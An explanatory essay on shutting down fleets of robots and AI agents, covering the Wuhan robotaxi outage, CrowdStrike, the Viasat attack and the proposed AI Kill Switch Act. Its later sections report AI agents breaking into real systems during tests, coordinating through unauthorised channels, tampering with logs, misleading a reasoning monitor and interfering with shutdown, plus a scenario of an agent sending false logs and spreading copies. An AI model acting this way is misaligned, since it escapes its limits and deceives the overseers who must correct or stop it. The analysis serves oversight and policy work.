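The harm also depends on how many nodes stop. One delivery robot parked against a wall leaves room for a wheelchair, but five thousand of them, each 70 centimetres long, would stretch three and a half kilometres if parked end to end.

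### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in traffic all over Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads, with their hazard lights flashing.

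The police reported no injuries and blamed a suspected system failure. A traffic officer said the outage affected at least 100 cars (The Express Tribune, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours.

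For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed Lu Guanggu, whose robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated ring road. Nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. Wang also mentions online videos of vehicles that had run into the back of other stopped taxis.

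Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

The leading explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), presents it as fact and says the lost connection triggered a "minimum risk" rule that made each car stop where it was. The commentary cites no source for this, so it remains a plausible guess.

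If the guess is right, each car in Wuhan would have stopped because it lost its signal and followed its keep-alive rule, without anyone ordering it to stop. Stopping would then have been a badly chosen safe state, because it seems cautious for a single car but is dangerous when a hundred cars do it. Zhu said that the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. To do that without a connection, a car needs an onboard program that can find the roadside by itself.

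China's regulators seem to have reached the same conclusion. According to the ifeng commentary, a draft mandatory standard completed in June would require a car to rely on its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026) reports that the authorities have also proposed legislation with specific duties for autonomous vehicles and their makers.

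The failure also affected companies whose cars had kept running. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story citing unnamed sources, reports that China stopped issuing new permits, so no company could add robotaxis or enter another city. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. But San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that robotaxi permits were in force again after several months, which fits the Bloomberg account. Wuhan residents could book Baidu's cars again from August, but only in outlying districts.

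### An update that blocked its own repair

A single faulty update can stop far more machines than the Wuhan failure did. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a small data file to the Windows computers it protects. CrowdStrike later explained that its program expected 21 values for one kind of rule but received only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have accessed. The program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

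CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected organisations included airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights.

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that already had it. They loaded it each time they started and usually crashed again before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person first needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed.

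CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were back online six days later. That was possible because thousands of organisations used their own staff to repair their machines, whereas a fleet operator would have to do all the work itself. At 15 minutes each, repairing a million robots would take 250,000 hours. A thousand technicians working eight hours a day would need about a month, not counting the time to find the robots.

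A firmware shutdown would use the same kind of channel as the CrowdStrike update and reach at least as deep into the machine. That depth helps stop a misbehaving program, but it leaves fewer layers underneath from which to undo a mistake. Checking the file's signature would not have helped, because the file really did come from CrowdStrike.

A ticket system such as CIDER offers better protection, because a robot that crashed after using up its boot ticket would start its recovery program next. This works as long as the faulty update has not also changed the recovery program. An operator should therefore change that program very rarely, and never in an emergency.

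### Stopping some nodes and not others

Shutting down only part of a fleet can be more dangerous than shutting down none of it when the nodes depend on one another. For example, two robots carrying a wardrobe down a staircase are in danger if the lower one receives a stop order and the upper one doesn't.

Critch and Krueger discuss shutdown mainly for single systems, but they warn against assuming that a method that works for one will work for many. A self-driving car can hand control to its driver, but an automated air traffic control system would have to hand control to several people at once, who would then need to coordinate while aircraft were still in the air. They also point out that a group of machines has to divide responsibilities among its members. When one stops, either the others take over its share of the work or that work goes undone.

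Shutting down some devices can overload the rest. Suppose home batteries are supplying a district during a power cut. Each provides 4 kilowatts, and a protective switch disconnects any battery that has to provide more than 5. If the operator stops 10% of them, the rest have to provide 4.4 kilowatts each, which they can do. If it stops 25%, the rest have to provide 5.3 kilowatts each, so their switches trip and the whole district loses power. In general, if every node is running at a fraction u of its capacity and total demand stays the same, the operator can stop at most a share 1 − u of the nodes without overloading the rest. For the batteries, that is 1 − 0.8, or 20%.

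A retry storm has the opposite limit, a minimum size for the shutdown. In Charapko's example, the overload ends only if the operator switches off more than a third of the clients. A network could easily have both limits. If its nodes run at 80% of capacity and also sustain a loop that only a one-third cut would break, any partial shutdown large enough to break the loop would overload the remaining nodes. The operator then has to reduce demand first or stop everything.

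To stop part of a fleet safely, the server has to know which nodes depend on each other. A record of processor time and battery level does not contain this information. The robots could also log their joint tasks, and the stop order could let them finish those tasks before shutting down. This would delay the stop by the length of the longest joint task.

### Why an operator waits

The operator may also delay a shutdown because of its cost, and the delay can do harm. In Hall's article, Michael Vermeer of RAND doubted that companies would use a kill switch, given the cost.

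Suppose parking the robots in one city for a day costs the operator $200,000. If the charger queue grows out of control, the operator will lose $400,000 in fines and repairs, and other people will lose $1.6 million through blocked streets and late ambulances. An operator that counts only its own money will order the stop once it thinks the queue is more than 50% likely to grow out of control, because the stop costs half as much as the loss it would prevent. If it counted everyone's losses, which total $2 million, it would act at 10%. (Both thresholds assume that the stop prevents all of the damage and does none itself.) If the evidence takes 40 minutes to raise the estimate from 10% to 50%, and the number of affected robots doubles every ten minutes, 16 times as many robots will be affected by the time the operator acts.

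A bad stop also burdens people other than the operator. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, complained at a hearing in March 2026 that police and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. An operator that doesn't pay for this help has little reason to spend money on a better safe state.

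Waymo has suspended service without an order when its own property was at risk. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators destroyed or damaged at least six of its cars. According to Gioino, the company suspended service downtown and paused it again during later protests. Regulators can give operators a similar reason to act by charging them for blocked roads, though a charge for every stopped car would give them another reason not to stop their cars.

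### Responses short of a full stop

Eran Kahana of Stanford told Hall that he thinks of a kill switch as a collection of actions that "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system. Milder actions do less damage when the alarm is false, but they require the operator to know more about what is going wrong.

| Response | What the operator must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling: every node works more slowly | Which activity drives the behaviour | The behaviour still grows, only later |
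| Quarantine: suspected nodes lose contact with the others | Which nodes are affected | It misses nodes that show no sign yet |
| Rollback: nodes return to earlier software | That a recent change is to blame | The behaviour outlasts the change that started it |
| Pause in one region or one kind of place | Where the harm occurs | Nodes already there have to get out |
| Full stop | That every node can reach a safe state | The stopped nodes cause harm of their own |

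Throttling is a good first response to the charger queue, because the operator can limit every robot to one booking an hour before anyone has found the cause. Quarantine would help less, because the robots react to the queue itself and would still book early if they were cut off from each other's messages.

A rollback is quick if the trouble began with last night's update, but an existing queue could continue under the old rule. A robot protected against old firmware rejects any version older than its own, including a rollback, so the developers have to sign the old code again under a new version number. They can prepare that file in advance with every release.

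Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 is the best-documented pause of this kind. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how another tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo extended the pause to everywhere else it offered freeway rides.

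Waymo's pause on freeway trips affected five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The cars continued to serve more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets in those areas and everywhere else the company operated. Waymo also continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

The pause was cheap compared with parking the whole fleet, and a cheaper pause gives an operator reason to act sooner. If a pause costs the operator in the earlier example $20,000 instead of $200,000 and works equally well, the operator will order it once the danger is 5% likely, instead of 50%. Even so, Waymo paused nationwide only after the state had acted. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes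 between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. No one was hurt, which may have made it easier for Waymo to carry on.

It was also the second such pause of the year, as Waymo had left the freeways in May after similar incidents in construction zones. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return with updated software. California's regulator observed in November that the problem had persisted despite those corrections, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026). Both pauses contained the problem. The November recall covered 4,488 cars, and at the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways.

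Freeway driving suits a pause unusually well, because a car's map already shows which roads are freeways. Floods are harder to exclude, because the limit depends on a forecast, which can be wrong. Waymo's cars could slow down before standing water on faster roads without stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that in April 2026 the company applied an interim remedy that excluded further conditions with a raised risk of flooding. If nobody knows yet what triggers an emergent behaviour, there might be no particular road or condition to exclude.

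### An attack through the management network

Everything so far assumes that the operator controls the server. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems belonging to customers of Viasat, which sold internet access across Europe through its KA-SAT satellite. They did this through Viasat's own management network.

By Viasat's account, the intruders got in through a badly configured VPN device, which gives staff remote access to internal systems. From there they moved to the part of the network that manages the modems and sent legitimate commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote essential data in each modem's memory, so it could no longer connect. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere lost service. Viasat shipped almost 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the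 European Union blamed Russia.

Viasat found no sign that the attackers had used its system for distributing firmware. An ordinary management command could disable the modems, so signed updates would not have protected them. An operator that guards its firmware keys but lets any logged-in employee send a "park" command, or a command that erases storage, has the same vulnerability.

The attack also showed the value of a good safe state. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote satellite connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept producing electricity in automatic mode because they did not need permission from a server to run.

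### Nvidia's case against built-in kill switches

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in a blog post that chips should contain no kill switches or backdoors. Some American politicians wanted AI chips to include features that would let the government track or disable them. Reber replied that anyone who stole the means of control could use it too, and that such features would create a single point of failure in chips that hospitals, banks and power companies use. He argued that the flaw would be permanent because nobody can replace a circuit after the chip leaves the factory. He accepted remote-wipe functions on phones because they are optional software under the owner's control.

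Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask whether the chips it sold in China contained backdoors. But the attack on Viasat supports Nvidia's central claim that attackers can turn an operator's own controls against its devices.

Reber's historical example, the Clipper chip, is less convincing. The chip was a 1993 US government design for encrypted telephones that would have let officials decode calls with stored keys. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users evade the government's access but did not give outsiders that access. The example is better evidence that built-in controls may fail when officials need them than that criminals will capture them.

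The argument against kill switches is also weaker for fleets than for chips. The owner of an Nvidia chip decides whether to install new firmware, so a kill switch would give an outsider a power that nobody had before. A delivery robot already installs any firmware its operator signs, so a separate stop command adds fairly little danger. A fleet operator that refused to build one would still face most of the risk, without the benefit of being able to stop the robots.

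The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall reported in September that it was still in committee.

### Guarding the switch, and what it costs in time

To avoid a single point of failure, the key that authorises a shutdown can be split among several holders, so that no single person or machine can give the order. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number, such as 7, and the owner hides it as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each holder gets one point on the line, such as (1, 10) or (2, 13). Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the key, but any two holders can work out the line and recover the 7. To require three holders, the owner uses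 a parabola instead. Newer schemes, called threshold signatures, let the holders sign an order together without ever reassembling the key on one computer.

Computers can combine their shares within seconds, but people take longer. Suppose five managers each hold a share, and the time each takes to answer a call is exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes. Suppose also that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given share.

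| Who can order a stop | Average wait | Chance that a thief can order one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 1 minute | 23% |
| One named manager | 5 minutes | 5% |
| Any three of the five | 3.9 minutes | 0.12% |
| All five | 11.4 minutes | 0.00003% |

Requiring any three of the five to agree is quicker and safer than relying on one named manager, because the decision doesn't have to wait for the two slowest to respond. It takes about three minutes longer than letting any one of them act alone. In that time, a behaviour that doubles every ten minutes grows by about a fifth. One that doubles every 8.5 seconds, as the Slammer worm did, would double about 20 times, but any rule that waits for a person would be too slow to contain it.

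The last column depends on the thefts being independent. If all five managers log in through the same VPN device, an intruder who controls it may obtain every share at once. The wait covers only the time to answer the call, and managers who also have to agree that an emergency exists may need much longer.

Approvers can also come from different organisations, as when a device accepts only firmware that both the developer and the operator have signed. This protects against a dishonest employee or a break-in at one company. Approval is slow when the developer's office is closed at night, unless both sides keep someone on call. Critch and Krueger describe a meeting scheduler, used for six months by researchers at the University of Southern California, that chose whom to ask by weighing how good each person's decision was likely to be against the chance of getting an answer and the harm from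 delay. A stop request could move on to the next manager in the same way.

The operator can also limit how quickly robots can be stopped. If the robots enforce a limit of 10,000 stops a minute across the fleet, an intruder who goes unnoticed for ten minutes can stop 100,000 of them instead of the whole million. The operator could still stop a thousand robots it knows are misbehaving within the first minute, but a genuine shutdown of the entire fleet would take an hour and 40 minutes.

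A limit on the number of shutdown orders must be enforced outside the server, because an intruder who controls the server can change its settings. A separate computer with its own key could count the orders and stop signing them once they reach the limit. Alternatively, the robots in each city could accept only orders signed with that city's key, so a national shutdown would need hundreds of signatures.

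An operator could require more approvals for orders that can do more damage. An order to park for one hour and then resume could need a single approval and reach every robot at once. New firmware, or anything else that overwrites memory, could need three approvals and a staged rollout. Someone who stole one approval key could then interrupt the fleet until the operator revoked the key, but could not overwrite the robots' memory as attackers did with Viasat's modems.

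Stopping the nodes for an hour is harmless only if they stop in a safe place. If taxis halt in the fast lane, an attacker with one stolen key could repeat the Wuhan stoppage in every city on the same evening. The program that brings a car to the roadside therefore has to be in the car already, in storage that the server cannot change.

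## Networks whose nodes are capable AI agents

The booking rule behind the charger queue reacts to other robots but not to the operator, whereas an AI agent built on a large language model can take both into account. It can also plan many steps ahead, log in to other companies' systems with passwords and access tokens, and reason about whether anyone is checking its work. Containing a network of such agents requires the same six conditions, but most are harder to meet.

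Only the trace may improve when the nodes are AI agents, because agents usually write out their reasoning and commands as text, and an operator can store all of it. This transcript can reveal a break-in that leaves no mark in a resource log. But the agent writes the transcript itself, and unlike a faulty battery gauge, which misleads the server by accident, it could write a misleading account because it predicts how the reader will respond.

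A stop order is less certain to work on an agent with credentials than on a robot, which stops when its motors are off. If the agent has opened an account with a cloud company, it may leave a program running there after the operator shuts the agent down. The operator therefore has to cancel every credential the agent has used, including any missing from the operator's own list. The server is also more exposed, because agents often run inside the operator's network, close to the machines that log and stop them.

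How much of this an operator can manage depends mainly on who controls the computer that runs the model.

### Agents on the operator's own hardware

A company that runs both the agents and their model on its own machines can, much like the operator of the robot fleet, end a process or disconnect a server without the agent's cooperation. Michael Vermeer of RAND, who called a local cut-off technically trivial, also told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

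In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four such incidents, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in test environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open. In each case one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to conceal evidence.

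Although the transcripts were available, an incident from January went unnoticed until August. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the set that contained it. A second search covered 481 million. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a rate too low for any team of human readers to handle.

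A monitor can also be misled by an agent's reasoning. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and the monitor concluded from this reasoning that no real harm was taking place. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Checking what an agent does is useful because, like the charger's electricity meter, it doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

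The finding of no concealment is encouraging, but it rests on only four incidents. In later questioning, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The finding also does not cover a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access for a test.

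OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger failure, in which agents undergoing a cybersecurity test in July got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments worked together through an unauthorised channel. It also reports attempts to tamper with logs. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in laboratory tests. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

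OpenAI controlled the hardware throughout, so its response is a fair test of the easiest setting. In the technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel.
- On 27 June, an automated alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages.
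- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and then stop the test.
- By 23 July, staff had reported every workload using that family of models shut down. They found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

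These dates support Vermeer's view of the switch itself, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it decided to. Most of the delay came before that decision, when staff had evidence of trouble but did not understand how serious it was. The restart on 7 July shows the danger of assuming that a contained problem has been fixed. The version found on 29 July shows that even a company with full control of its machines can lose track of what is running on them.

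OpenAI has since changed its rule so that doubt leads to a pause. After the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This is sensible for research tests, where a mistaken pause causes some delay, but one would do much more harm in a service that hospitals use.

Half an hour may still be too slow, because agents can pass on a message in seconds. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would save time but make false alarms more harmful.

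### Agents on users' machines

OpenClaw is an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent on a person's own computer. It carries out each action the model chooses and sends back the result, and the model then chooses the next one. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that people can decide for themselves to use such programs, whereas an employee might first have to ask a compliance department.

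Many users connect OpenClaw to a model in a company's datacentre. The company cannot install firmware on a user's computer or switch the computer off, but the agent needs a reply from the model before each decision, so the replies work like a keep-alive signal. If the company suspends the user's account, the agent can make no further decisions and leaves any current task unfinished. Programs it has already started may keep running, such as a script that sends an email every hour.

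The company also has a useful log, because the agent sends it the results of earlier actions with each request. But the company doesn't see what happens on the computer between requests. If two users' agents negotiate with each other, they appear in the log as two unrelated accounts, and if one of them uses a rival's model, each company logs only one agent's side of the conversation.

An operator whose only switch stops the whole model has a strong reason to hesitate, since most of the people it would cut off have done nothing wrong. According to Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, a Commerce Department export-control directive of 12 June 2026 led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu complains that the government had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

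This control works only while the agent depends on the company. A user can connect OpenClaw to a different model by changing a setting, and an agent with permission to edit its own settings could in principle do the same. If the new model runs on the user's own computer, no company can stop the agent by withholding replies.

### Agents with no central dependence

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot stop it by suspending an account. Such copies resemble a peer-to-peer botnet, except that they need not contact one another and so may have no common weakness to exploit. OpenAI expects openly available models to be about as capable as its test agents soon.

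A developer can lose control of copies of its model even if the weights are secret. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs.

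Colgan and colleagues describe six steps people could take against an out-of-control AI system. The later steps are more costly and less precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
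| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the datacentre | Datacentre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a disconnection from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, the owner of the building | There are many connections to block, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
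| Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not cut power to data centres both quickly and lawfully. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Finding the building where a model is running may also be hard, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller and more numerous.

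Having several steps after detection ought to help, because only one of the five has to work, whereas all six conditions for containment must hold. If each step had a 30% chance of failing and the failures were independent, all five would fail about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ is 0.24%). But a capable system could cause the failures. Colgan and colleagues write that it might persuade or deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to act. The one-in-400 figure would then no longer apply, and detection would matter even more because every other step depends on it.

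Colgan and colleagues also accept that shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can set itself up elsewhere before the authorities can find it and issue an order. As with blocking worms one machine at a time, the outbreak shrinks only if each copy starts fewer than one new copy, on average, before it is shut down. Suppose each running copy starts another every ten days. If the authorities find and shut down each copy after five days on average, it starts half a new copy on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If the need for a court order stretches that to 30 days, each copy starts three, and the outbreak grows. The first American warrant for deleting PlugX came about eleven months after Sekoia had taken over its control server.

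Vermeer doesn't really disagree with this. In Hall's article, the tools for isolating a system work as long as defenders know where it is running, but Vermeer calls doing any of this globally "an almost impossible thing to do". The incidents of 2026 took place in tests run by organisations that could end them. In Colgan's scenario, by contrast, the owner of the machines is deceived and the developer has no power to step in.

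Vermeer has explored using AI agents to track down and disrupt a rogue system, an idea Hall describes as far more speculative. Those agents would form another autonomous network that needs containing. The licensing schemes for AI chips could in theory stop copies of a rogue system in unknown places, but no working prototypes exist.

### Watching agents from different organisations

Emergent behaviour arises between agents, so detecting it requires seeing both sides of their interactions. In their August 2026 analysis for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues classify networks by the rules their agents share.

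The simplest case is an insurer that runs every agent in its claims department. It can set the rules for all of them and record every exchange. In a shared marketplace, buyers and sellers bring their own agents but agree to common rules. The company that runs the platform can record what passes between the agents and remove any that misbehave, but it can't reprogram them. On the open internet, agents deal with strangers under no common authority, and nobody can watch the interactions as a whole or stop them.

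These categories describe who the agents deal with, which is independent of where the model runs. A company can run all its agents on its own servers and still be unable to see the other party's side of an exchange once it lets them do business with strangers. Reid and colleagues stress that this is a deployment choice and has little to do with how capable the agents are.

Suppose five companies each have a thousand robots in the charger queue. Each company's log records only its own thousand, so an alarm set at five thousand never goes off. Each company can also park only its own robots, a fifth of the total. Charapko's overloaded system recovers only after a cut of more than a third. If the queue behaved the same way, no single company could end it, and the first to park its robots would leave its chargers to its competitors.

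Finding out afterwards who caused the harm is also difficult. Reid and colleagues note that some outcomes have no single point of failure, as with the groups of agents that developed a preference none of them had at first. An agent may keep its identity for only one task, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter it. Identity registers and shared logs could restore some visibility, but in an open network they depend on organisations choosing to take part, and a harmful agent's owner has the least reason to do so.

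This is mostly a problem of the near future. Reid and colleagues spoke with a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. More often, agents interacted by accident through shared documents, calendars or code. But consumers' agents had begun to use companies' online services as customers, which brings strangers' agents into contact with systems built for people.

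### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give the government a formal way to order an AI system stopped. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and that the company offers to others, for example as a hosted service. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

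Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of them. These include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor.

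If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order any of those stops, in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, and the department would check that the company had carried out the order.

The bill mainly addresses two of the six conditions: whether the nodes obey and whether someone orders the stop. The required capability and the inspection address the first. The emergency power addresses the second by taking the decision away from a company that would lose business by stopping. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving users to an earlier version. This requirement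 answers Lieu's complaint about the June directive, at least on paper.

The bill does much less for the other conditions. It doesn't require companies to keep any particular log or to search it. Fifteen days is a long wait for a report of something that spreads in hours. The department can act only once an incident has occurred. The bill also contains no security rules for the switch, although a thief who obtained it could cut off every user of a major model.

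The bill reaches agents on a company's own hardware and agents that depend on its hosted model. It largely does not reach copies of published weights, because the developer cannot stop them and the bill exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That criticism is partly unfair to this bill, which requires a working switch, but it applies fully once a copy has left the developer's machines.

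The bill might not have applied to the incidents of 2026 either. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and both Anthropic's four cases and the Hugging Face intrusion began in tests. A lawyer could argue that a test stops being a test when the agent breaks into a real company, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was also an internal one that OpenAI had not offered to anyone.

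Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported at the end of November that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
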